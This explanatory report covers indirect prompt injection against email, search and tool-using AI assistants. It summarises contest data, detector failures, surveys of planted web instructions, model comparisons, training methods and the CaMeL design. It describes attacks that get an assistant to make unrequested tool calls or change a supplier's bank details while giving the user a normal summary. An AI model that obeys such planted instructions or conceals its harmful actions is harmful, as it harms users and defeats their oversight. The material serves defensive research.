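Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes an assistant that could retrieve messages from a user's mailbox and call tools. Each contestant played a stranger who could only email that user. The user then made an everyday request, such as asking for a summary of the latest messages about a project. The contestant succeeded if the assistant made a specified tool call that the user had not requested, such as sending a particular message to a particular address.

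The contest had 40 levels. Each level combined one of two models with one of five defences and one retrieval setting, so there must have been four settings. The settings differed in how many emails the software put into the context, where the stranger's email appeared among them, and whether the contestant also had to extract data from the mailbox. In some settings the software always retrieved the stranger's email, while in others the email had to match the user's question.

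The contest used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. Both models date from 2024, so the contest's success rates are a poor guide to how often an attack works on a 2026 model. The contest is still useful for showing where attacks fail.

Teams earned points for each level they solved, with a bonus for solving it early or if few other teams solved it, and the top four teams shared $10,000. Contestants knew which defence they faced and could revise their emails to get past it, so their attacks were *adaptive attacks*. However, they could not read the assistant's replies. The winner complained about this in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), saying that a real attacker would test on their own account first.

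The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 621 people in 224 teams. A second round, with stronger defences, began in March 2025. Over both rounds, 839 people sent 208,095 different submissions. The public data contain about 460,000 attempts, so contestants must have tried many emails more than once.

### Success as a product

An attack of this kind has to get through four stages. Let p₁ be the probability that the software retrieves the stranger's email when the user asks a question. Let p₂ be the probability that the email then passes detection, p₃ the probability that the model then follows it and makes a tool call, and p₄ the probability that the call has the recipient and content the attacker wants. Each of the last three is a conditional probability, which counts only emails that got through the earlier stages. The chance of success is

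P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Suppose a stranger emails Marta, hoping that her assistant will send back the prices her company pays. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Stage | Probability | Chance of success if this stage were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved (p₁) | 0.05 | 9% |
| Passes detection (p₂) | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Followed (p₃) | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| Correct tool call (p₄) | 0.6 | 0.75% |

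The chance of success is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0045, or about one in 220. Retrieval limits this attacker most, because getting the email retrieved every time would raise the chance to 9 percent, while wording that the model always followed would raise it only to 1.5 percent.

Marta might do that for the attacker by accident. If she asks the assistant to summarise this morning's mail, it also reads strangers' messages, as Copilot does. The attack then has a 9 percent chance of success, even though the attacker has not improved it. A company's risk therefore depends partly on what its employees ask the assistant.

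### Where the contestants' emails stopped

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) sorted the submissions from both rounds by the stage they reached. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Stage reached | Share of all submissions | Share of those that reached the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 98.2% | 98.2% |
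| Passed detection | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| Produced a tool call | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Correct recipient and content | 0.72% | 42% |

Retrieval stopped almost no attackers, and detection stopped about half. The step that the fewest completed was getting the model to act on an email that no detector had caught.

These stages are not independent. About 10 percent of submissions led the model to make a tool call, including those that a detector caught. The detectors caught roughly 83 percent of these emails, compared with 51 percent of all retrieved emails, so text that worked on the model was apparently easier to detect. Multiplying separate measurements of the detectors and the model would suggest that about 5 percent of submissions passed detection and produced a tool call, three times the true share.

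The *attack success rate* of 0.72 percent is the share of all attempts that succeeded, so every failed experiment lowers it. In the first round, the average team made about 41 attempts per level. The two best entrants, one of them a person working alone, each solved 36 of the 40 levels, or 90 percent. The share of levels solved is more relevant for a company worried about a patient attacker. That figure may still overstate the danger, because contestants could fail hundreds of times without consequences, while a run of blocked emails from one sender might make a real security team suspicious.

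### The defences

*Spotlighting* marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The software may put special markers around the text, encode it, or insert a marker before every token. This is meant to lower p₃, but like GPT-4o mini's training to rank instructions by their source, it works only if the model behaves as intended. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls such marking annotation and distinguishes it from enforcement, in which code removes the text or rejects the action.

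The contest had three ways to detect an attack, all meant to lower p₂:

- Prompt Shields is a classifier that Microsoft trained to recognise prompt injection from the text alone.
- A second language model acted as a judge and decided whether the text contained an attack. A judge needs no special training, but it is also a language model reading a stranger's text, so it can be misled too.
- TaskTracker inspects a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It records them once when the model has the user's request and again when the model has processed the outside material. A simple classifier then examines the difference for signs that the model has drifted to another task.

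The fifth defence combined the others, so a single email had to get past all of them at once.

None of the five defences was reliable on its own, and neither was the combination. Each of the five guarded eight levels, as did the combination. The two best entrants each beat all but four levels in the contest, so each must have beaten every defence, including the combination, on at least four of its eight levels.

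For the second round, Microsoft reused two of the retrieval settings and strengthened the defences. It blocked close copies and paraphrases of emails that had succeeded before, cleaned the incoming text, updated the detectors and the judge, and reworded the assistant's instructions to discourage it from obeying emails. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.81 to 0.34 percent.

The share of emails that passed detection barely changed, from 50.6 to 48.5 percent, while the share that led to a tool call (including emails that a detector caught) fell from 11.1 to 6.3 percent. This suggests that the new instructions helped more than the new detectors, but it is not conclusive. The contestants had also learned from the first round, and someone who knows that the old emails are on a blocklist will write different ones.

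### Retrieval as a barrier

A search ranks documents by how well they match a question, and a bare instruction to an assistant matches few questions people ask. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 standard search collections covering subjects such as finance, medicine and general knowledge, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each collection, the researchers took 100 ordinary queries, planted one hostile text per query, and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. Hostile text that had not been adapted to the search never ranked that high. The paper also showed that a deliberate attacker can overcome this barrier, so it is not dependable.

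They also criticise earlier experiments that guaranteed retrieval, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email. That objection is fair for claims about document search in general, but less persuasive for mailboxes, since people do ask assistants to go through their latest mail.

Hostile text also gets much further when it is part of a document that belongs in the results. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to genuine product descriptions in a shopping search to get the products recommended. The system retrieved ten products, had a model rerank them, and passed the top five to a model that wrote the recommendation. The team tried seven attacks on descriptions that had originally ranked tenth. On average, about 80 percent of the altered descriptions were still among the ten retrieved, and the rest dropped out because the added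 text made them a worse match.

With keyword search, one of the seven attacks survived retrieval in 91 percent of 200 trials, survived reranking in 62.5 percent, and succeeded in 48 percent. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, cite this example and recommend reporting both cumulative rates like these and the conditional rate at each stage. Here the conditional rate at the last stage is 48 / 62.5, or 77 percent. A test that gave the model the attacked description directly would measure a rate close to that, and readers might think the attack worked three times in four.

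Reranking did not always help the defence. When the test held the ten retrieved products fixed, reranking moved the attacked descriptions up the list, which made the attacks more successful on average. Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests, which left out retrieval and reranking, overstated the danger considerably for some attacks and only moderately for others.

A company can also deliberately use retrieval as a safeguard. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that scores each search result for signs of manipulation and of embedded instructions, withholds suspicious results, and replaces them with results from further down the list. In tests on 300 scientific queries with four kinds of planted page, the filter cut the share of planted pages reaching the top ten from 85–94 percent, depending on the search method, to 14–16 percent. It wrongly withheld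 about 0.6 percent of harmless results and hardly changed search quality.

In a follow-up, the team gave two small models 104 planted pages without the filter and could not confirm that either model obeyed any of them. The filter had lowered p₁ a great deal, but because p₃ was already at or near zero, the success rate had almost no room to fall. The pages were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would work against people who revise their pages to get past it, as the contestants revised their emails.

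### What later tests add

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested assistants that answer questions from web pages, using 6,200 pages in the style of social media. Without defences, planted instructions succeeded for 24.9 percent of queries on average. Removing hidden content from the pages cut this rate to 13.1 percent, while normalising unusual characters cut it to 21.3 percent. Combining both defences with a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage cut it to 4.7 percent. The combination probably worked better because each defence dealt with a different way of hiding text.

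Guo and Wei then compared their original attacks with adapted ones on pages from real websites. With all defences on, adaptation raised the success rate only from 4.3 to 5.4 percent. That is encouraging, but a prepared set of adapted attacks is a weaker test than hundreds of people competing for money. If attempts were independent, even a 5 percent success rate would give an attacker an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 41 attempts, the contest's average per level.

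Detectors can also do worse when attacks change. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on examples of the attacks in their shopping test, and it recognised them almost perfectly. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on the contest's first round to predict which emails would pass the contest's defences, then tested it on the second round. Their detector had an F1 score of 0.82 on a random sample of the data but only 0.46 on the later round. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases a detector finds with how often it is right. A company that tests a detector on a random sample of known attacks will therefore probably overestimate how well it will work on new ones.

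The same study tested five published detectors on 1,272 examples of hostile instructions in tool results, at settings that kept false alarms low. All five missed every example. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model used as a judge, caught 75 percent of the examples and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of a set of harmless texts written to look suspicious. But the company has to pay for another model call on every text the judge checks.

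False alarms could make a detector useless in an office. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two collections of attacks, and it flagged 65 percent of those harmless texts, many of which contained words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Such a detector might block an email from a supplier who asks Marta to ignore the previous invoice. When the researchers added similar harmless texts to the training data, the share it flagged fell to 0.6 percent.

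They recommend checking the tool call as well as the email, because they found it easier to predict whether a call would have the attacker's intended recipient than whether an email would produce a call. The statistical support for this is weaker than their F1 score of 0.94 for the recipient suggests. Most calls in the contest did have the intended recipient, so a program that always predicted yes would also have scored well. The detector scored 0.63 on a measure that corrects for this, where guessing scores 0.5.

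A better reason to check the call is that the software can compare it with the user's request. Marta asked for a summary, so a message to an unknown address is suspicious even if the email that prompted it looks harmless.

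## How often hostile text is met and how often it works

In the LLMail-Inject contest, nearly every request brought an attacker's email into the context. An ordinary company also needs to know how often its assistants read hostile text at all, and how much damage one success would do. A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = N × p × h.

N is the number of hostile texts that the company's assistants read in a year, p is the chance that a given text achieves the attacker's aim, and h is the average harm when it does. Retrieval, the first stage, affects N, and the later stages, up to the tool call, determine p.

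Suppose that the assistants at Marta's company read 50 hostile texts a year and that one in 100 succeeds (both figures are invented). An attack would then succeed about once every two years. If the assistants can only display text, a successful attack might cause an hour of confusion. If they can edit supplier records, it might send a month's payments to the wrong bank account. Researchers have measured how common planted instructions are on the public web and how often they work in contests, but the harm from a successful attack, h, depends on each company's own tools and data.

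### Planted instructions on the public web

Two surveys from 2026 searched Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for text that tries to direct AI systems. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google scanned several monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Its researchers searched for phrases common in such text, used the company's Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the first matches were false alarms, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

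Much of what remained was not dangerous to users. Google found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests that AI summaries add useful context, promotion of the site's own business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the user's files. Google thought the destructive example it examined was unlikely to work, and most writers seemed to be individuals experimenting or playing pranks. Few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

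Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32 percent. At that rate the total would triple in a year, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from. Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases and got 27,860 matches. After reviewing these, partly in groups and partly one by one, they confirmed 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) at 285 hosts.

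They found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The table shows the aims of all 15,387 instructions. Some had more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
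| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

The disruptive group includes 157 instructions meant to make the system run commands. A company whose assistant is connected to many tools would fear these and the 13 in the last row most, and together they make up about 1 percent of the total. The promotional instructions could also cost Marta money if she asked her assistant to compare suppliers.

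Site operators placed 81 percent of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites, and only 2 percent came from visitors' comments. Many of these operators seem to have been trying to keep companies from collecting their pages, so an assistant that produces nonsense and gives up is a good result for them.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 of them, presented the page containing each one in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. In another 654 trials, the model failed to produce a usable answer, typically because the page was too long for it, so these trials are not evidence of resistance.

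Models followed the instruction more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9 percent of trials) than when they received its HTML code (1.1 percent). The HTML often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, but once a program strips out the code, the passage looks like any other sentence. Developers have a reason to strip the code, because shorter pages cost less to process. They could avoid the problem by removing the hidden passages first, as Guo and Wei did in the tests described earlier.

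In six trials the model flagged the planted instruction and then followed it. A warning in an assistant's answer therefore does not prove that the attack failed.

### What the surveys leave out

Common Crawl skips login-only pages and most social media. In most of the attacks in the earlier sections, hostile text arrived through email, shared files, support tickets or customer records, and neither survey covered any of these. Nobody can work out the rate of hostile text in Marta's mailbox from the rate on public web pages.

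Private channels may carry more dangerous text than the public web. An attacker with a method that works would probably rather use it in an email than on a web page, because an email goes to a chosen company and few other people see it. A web page reaches whoever visits, and an archive may keep a copy for researchers to find. However, mail services already filter out a great deal of hostile mail. Companies that run both the mailboxes and the assistants, such as Microsoft and Google, are in the best position to count how much hostile text arrives by email.

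Even for the public web, the counts are lower bounds. Both teams searched for known phrases, so they would have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording. They could also have missed instructions that a website shows only to visitors that look like AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues mention that the security company Palo Alto Networks found disguised examples in its own traffic data. The search method also affects the finding that 54 templates account for 95 percent of the instructions, because searching for known phrases finds text that resembles them.

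Assistants open pages that match a request rather than a random sample, and the academic survey found higher rates of hostile text on sites for job listings, shopping and web hosting. If Marta asks about valve suppliers, her assistant may encounter planted promotion much more often than once in 124,000 pages. Even a rare attack can be serious. A single hostile issue title very probably led to the theft of Cline's publishing credential.

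### A contest against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest public measurement of how often hostile text works once a model has read it. The data come from a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

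In 18 scenarios the assistant used tools for work such as shopping or finance, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which the user had asked for something harmless. The participant wrote part of an email, file or web page that the assistant was about to read, to try to make it take a specified harmful action.

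On average, 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates correlated only weakly with the models' general ability, as measured by a hard science test (−0.31, not statistically significant). Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods mattered more.

The success rate depends on the denominator. Participants could read the assistant's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8 percent of the 67,634 attempts they submitted succeeded. The final results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a trial round. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Opus 4.5 could therefore accurately be described as either 0.5 percent or 35 percent vulnerable.

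Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the assistant. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, and the model always read their text. Real attackers usually have to guess at all of this. But participants' failed experiments lower the average, as they did in LLMail-Inject, so a skilled attacker with a working method may succeed much more often than 3.2 percent of the time.

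Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The team reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a Chinese open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company therefore gains little protection from using a model that few attackers have studied.

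### Hiding the attack from the user

A user who notices an attack can sometimes reverse the damage, so the contest required most attacks to stay hidden. It used two checks to decide whether an attack had succeeded. An ordinary program checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the assistant's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack. Every score had to be above 7 to pass. Attacks had to pass both checks in 32 of the scenarios, only the program's check in seven, and only the language model's check in two.

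If this kind of attack succeeded in Marta's case, the assistant would change a supplier's bank details and then give her a normal summary of the morning's mail. A log of its tool calls would show the change, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for most users to check.

Requiring attempts to pass the second judge as well lowers the reported rates. About 16 percent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action, and about 53 percent of those also passed the second judge, so about 8.5 percent of attempts met both conditions (0.16 × 0.53). For Opus 4.5, only 24 percent of the harmful actions passed, so its published rate of 0.5 percent implies that about 2 percent of attempts caused the harmful action. For payments and other actions that nobody can undo, the relevant figure is the higher one, which counts all harmful actions, because the harm is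 done whether or not Marta notices.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with new scenarios. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists rounds in late 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

The early 2026 round led to a fixed test that other companies can run. It has 28 scenarios, all with aims that are hard to reverse, such as stealing or destroying data. The organisers chose 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety dated 24 July, compares a number of models on this test. It gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

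| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison, and its own models did best. However, it tested them without the extra safeguards in its products and tested the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. That difference would tend to work against Anthropic's models. A larger concern is that some companies may have trained their models on similar attacks. After the first contest, Gray Swan gave participating companies the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Models trained on those attacks may do better on similar attacks than on unfamiliar ones.

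An attack's chance of success can vary greatly between versions of a model, as it does among the three GPT-5.6 models. If a software supplier switched from Sol to Luna to save money, that chance would more than double for its customers, who might never learn of the change.

### Many attempts

Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent for 15. If every attempt were an independent trial with the same chance, the second figure would be

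1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 0.030,

or 3.0 percent. Rounding doesn't explain the gap. The first figure could have been as low as 0.15 percent before rounding, but independence would still predict 2.2 percent.

The better explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always resists in 96 of 100 scenarios, and that in the other four each attempt has a 5 percent chance. A single attempt in a scenario picked at random succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds in an average of

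4 × (1 − 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 2.1

of the 100 scenarios. However long the attacker continues, the figure can never exceed 4 percent. More generally, if pᵢ is the chance in scenario i, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. When the pᵢ differ, this is always lower (for k above 1) than the result of putting the average chance into the formula.

The next table compares measured rates with the rates that independence would predict. The last row comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

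| Model and setting | Attempts (k) | Success at 1 | Success within k | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, fixed test | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fixed test | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed test | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding setting. The reported success rate for attacks on this model could therefore be 0, 17.8 or 78.6 percent. The weakness in operating a screen may not be limited to that version, because in the public contest attacks on Opus 4.5 also succeeded more often when it operated a screen (1.1 percent) than when it used ordinary tools (0.6 percent). Across all the contest's models, however, attacks succeeded most often when the models used ordinary tools (4.8 percent). A company needs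 figures for the model it uses, in the kind of work it gives that model.

### A thousand exposures

Suppose that the assistants at Marta's company, which has about 600 employees, read 1,000 well-made hostile texts in a year, fewer than two for each employee. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, and with independent trials, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86,

or about 86 percent.

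This calculation is a useful warning that a rate that sounds negligible for one email may not be negligible for a whole company. But real exposures are unlikely to be independent. In the public contest, very few first attempts worked against the Claude and GPT models, but at least half of the successful attacks worked again when the team reran them on the same models. The outcome therefore seems to depend much more on the particular text than on luck.

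Suppose that one hostile text in 250 works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is again 0.2 percent. If the company receives 1,000 different texts, the chance of at least one success is still about 86 percent. If a single attacker sends the same text to 1,000 mailboxes, the chance of any success is only 0.4 percent, but if the text does work, about 500 attacks succeed. The expected number of successes is two either way. The second situation would be harder to insure against, because the company would probably go years without an incident and then have hundreds at once.

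The 0.2 percent figure may also be wrong for the texts in question. It comes from attacks that the organisers selected because they worked on several models. Most planted text on the public web is much cruder, so multiplying the figure by a count of all hostile texts will overestimate the danger. But the figure could underestimate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, because the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first.

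### Training a model to prefer authorised instructions

Part of Opus 5's resistance to planted instructions comes from training. After a model has learned to predict text in general, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. To teach resistance, they create contexts in which the user requests one thing and a document or tool result contains an instruction to do another. They then pair two responses to the same context, one that carries out the user's request and treats the document or tool result as information, and one that follows the planted instruction.

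If C is the context, y⁺ the good response and y⁻ the bad one, a common method adjusts the model's internal numbers to increase

log P(y⁺ | C) − log P(y⁻ | C),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each response. Over many such pairs, the model becomes more likely to do what an authorised person asked. Researchers call this preference optimisation. In a related approach, the model acts in simulated tasks that contain attacks, and the training software rewards it for finishing the user's task without taking the harmful action. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it allows the attacks to change as the model improves.

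The training examples also have to include harmless guidance in documents. Otherwise, Marta's assistant might learn to ignore the note about the new order template along with the attacks. The developer has to define the difference between harmless guidance and attacks, and the model has to apply that distinction to documents nobody thought of during training.

In an April 2026 post about its Workspace office products, Google describes how testers continuously simulate attackers and the company uses what they find to prepare defences.

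Training makes the undesired response y⁻ less likely but never impossible, and it may be more likely in contexts that differ from the training examples. The public contest included SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model that Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The open-weight models in the contest were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models.

### Are success rates falling?

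Laboratories have reported large improvements between successive models on the same test. Anthropic's attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Its card for Sonnet 5 reports better resistance than Sonnet 4.6, and a later review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement in the models that followed. Anthropic stopped using an older Gray Swan test because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

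Other developers have made similar progress. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Reflection AI tested 11 open-weight models by planting a fixed message in tool results. On one of its two sets of tasks, the message succeeded in 17.9 percent of trials with DeepSeek V4 Flash and in none of 949 with the newer V4.1 Flash. OpenAI's figures, however, barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

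Critics reply that a fixed set of attacks can't show what an attacker will do after encountering the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. Anthropic cites that paper in its system card and warns that fixed tests "can provide a false sense of security".

Reflection AI's report on its model, Beam, includes tests with a fixed message and with an adaptive attacker, and the results differ widely. The fixed message succeeded in 3.1 percent of trials on one set of tasks and 3.6 percent on the other. When the company added a short rule to the developer's instructions telling the model to treat tool results as data, the rates fell to 0.3 percent and zero. The company also had Gray Swan attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that can make up to 200 attempts in each scenario and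 change its approach as it goes. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade could still find a working attack in most scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, and Reflection AI doesn't present the low fixed-message rates as evidence about adaptive attackers.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model does little, as with Fable 5's empty responses in Reco's test. On the first set of tasks, the fixed message succeeded in only 1.2 percent of trials with Nemotron 3 Ultra, but that model completed 61 percent of the ordinary tasks even without an attack, compared with 88 percent for Beam.

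The critics are right about the limits of fixed tests, but the improvement may still be real. Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that adapt, and reports that Opus 5 did better against them than Opus 4.8 in coding, operating a computer and browsing the web.

The figure a company should use depends on who is likely to attack it. For text left on a web page for any assistant that reads it, the success rate of a single attempt is a reasonable guide, and for the best models that rate is now very low. If a capable attacker is targeting the company and can keep trying, the company should use the chance that at least one of several hundred attempts will work. For Beam in Shade's tests, at least one attempt usually worked.

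## CaMeL, a design that fixes the plan before reading untrusted text

Training makes a model less likely to follow planted text, but a persistent attacker may still find text that works. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Debenedetti and colleagues assume that a model which reads untrusted text may obey it. Their design, CaMeL, tries to limit what an attacker can achieve when that happens. A model that has seen only the user's request decides on the steps, and ordinary code checks each step before it runs.

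### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in April 2023. In this pattern, one model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a second model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The first model refers to the second's results by name, such as "summary 1", and never receives their contents.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his pattern. If the model without tools looks up an email address in a document, text in that document can make it return the attacker's address. The other model then uses the tool the user wanted, but sends the file to that address.

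CaMeL keeps the two models, here called the planner and the extractor, and adds an *interpreter*, an ordinary program that runs other programs. A request goes through these steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls itself.
3. Where a line needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the extractor, which returns a value in the form the program asked for, such as an email address.
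4. The interpreter labels every value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

A value computed from other values takes its labels from them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rule. If z comes from x and y, then

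writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y),

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

When a value z is computed from x and y, anyone who could have influenced x or y could have influenced z, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. The labels record a separate set W of possible writers for each value. The planner's context contains nothing from retrieved documents.

The labels also help with the confused deputy problem, because they let the interpreter trace where each argument of a tool call came from. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", though they are tags on data, not keys like Hardy's.

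### Sending a drawing to an address in the notes

Suppose that Marta writes: "Send Paul the drawing he asked for at our last meeting. His address and the file's name are in the meeting notes." Paul is a colleague, and a supplier who attended the meeting can edit the notes. The planner might write this program:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Paul")
address = extract("Paul's email address", notes)
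name    = extract("file that Paul asked for", notes)
drawing = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=drawing)
```

The interpreter fills in the labels as it goes. The company's engineers wrote the drawing, and they, Marta and Paul may open it.

| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes`, `address`, `name` | Marta, Paul, the supplier | Marta, Paul, the supplier |
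| `drawing` | Marta, Paul, the supplier, the engineers | Marta, Paul |

The supplier could have influenced `drawing` because the notes determined which file the program fetched. The engineers are not among its permitted readers because they aren't allowed to read the notes. The rule is more cautious than necessary here, since the engineers could open the drawing directly.

Suppose the company's policy for `send_email` is that the software must ask the user before sending an attachment to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it.

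| Notes | Value of `address` | May the recipient read the drawing? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Paul's address | Yes | Send |
| Altered by the supplier | An address outside the company | No | Stop and ask Marta |

The program and the labels are the same in both cases. The altered notes changed one value, and the policy caught the change without anyone having to recognise hostile text. If the supplier had instead replaced the file's name with that of another drawing Paul is allowed to read, the interpreter would have sent Paul the wrong drawing.

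### What the design guarantees

CaMeL places tighter limits on which actions can run than on the values they receive. Untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program, because the planner finishes writing the program before the software opens any such text. The program can contain conditions and loops, so a document may affect which of the planned branches runs or how often a step repeats, but it can't create a new branch.

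CaMeL's only guarantee about the values in a call is that they satisfy the call's policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, states the general property that changing untrusted data cannot change any value the system's check accepts as trusted. In its example of a CaMeL-style email tool, the policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, so a stranger can't write the message but can choose who gets it. Willison's example has the opposite policy, which checks the recipient. The interpreter would enforce either policy perfectly, so the protection depends on choosing the right one.

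These guarantees hold only if the user's request and the developer's instructions are genuine, the planner, interpreter and tools work as intended, and the labels are correct. The first condition would have failed in SearchLeak and RovoBlast, where a link delivered the attacker's text as though the user had typed it. CaMeL's planner would have turned that text into a program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and *side channels*, which are indirect clues such as how long a program takes to run.

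A false statement in a document can also lead to a wrong answer without breaking any rule. If Marta asks which of three suppliers delivers fastest, and one quotation falsely promises two days, the extractor will correctly report two days and the answer will be wrong. Planted instructions can have the same effect, as in Costa and colleagues' example of an email that makes the extractor produce an empty summary. The software could help Marta judge each claim by showing which document it came from, but the labels don't show whether a supplier is telling the truth.

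### The AgentDojo results

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. In a security test, the assistant works on a user's task while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. A program then checks whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted.

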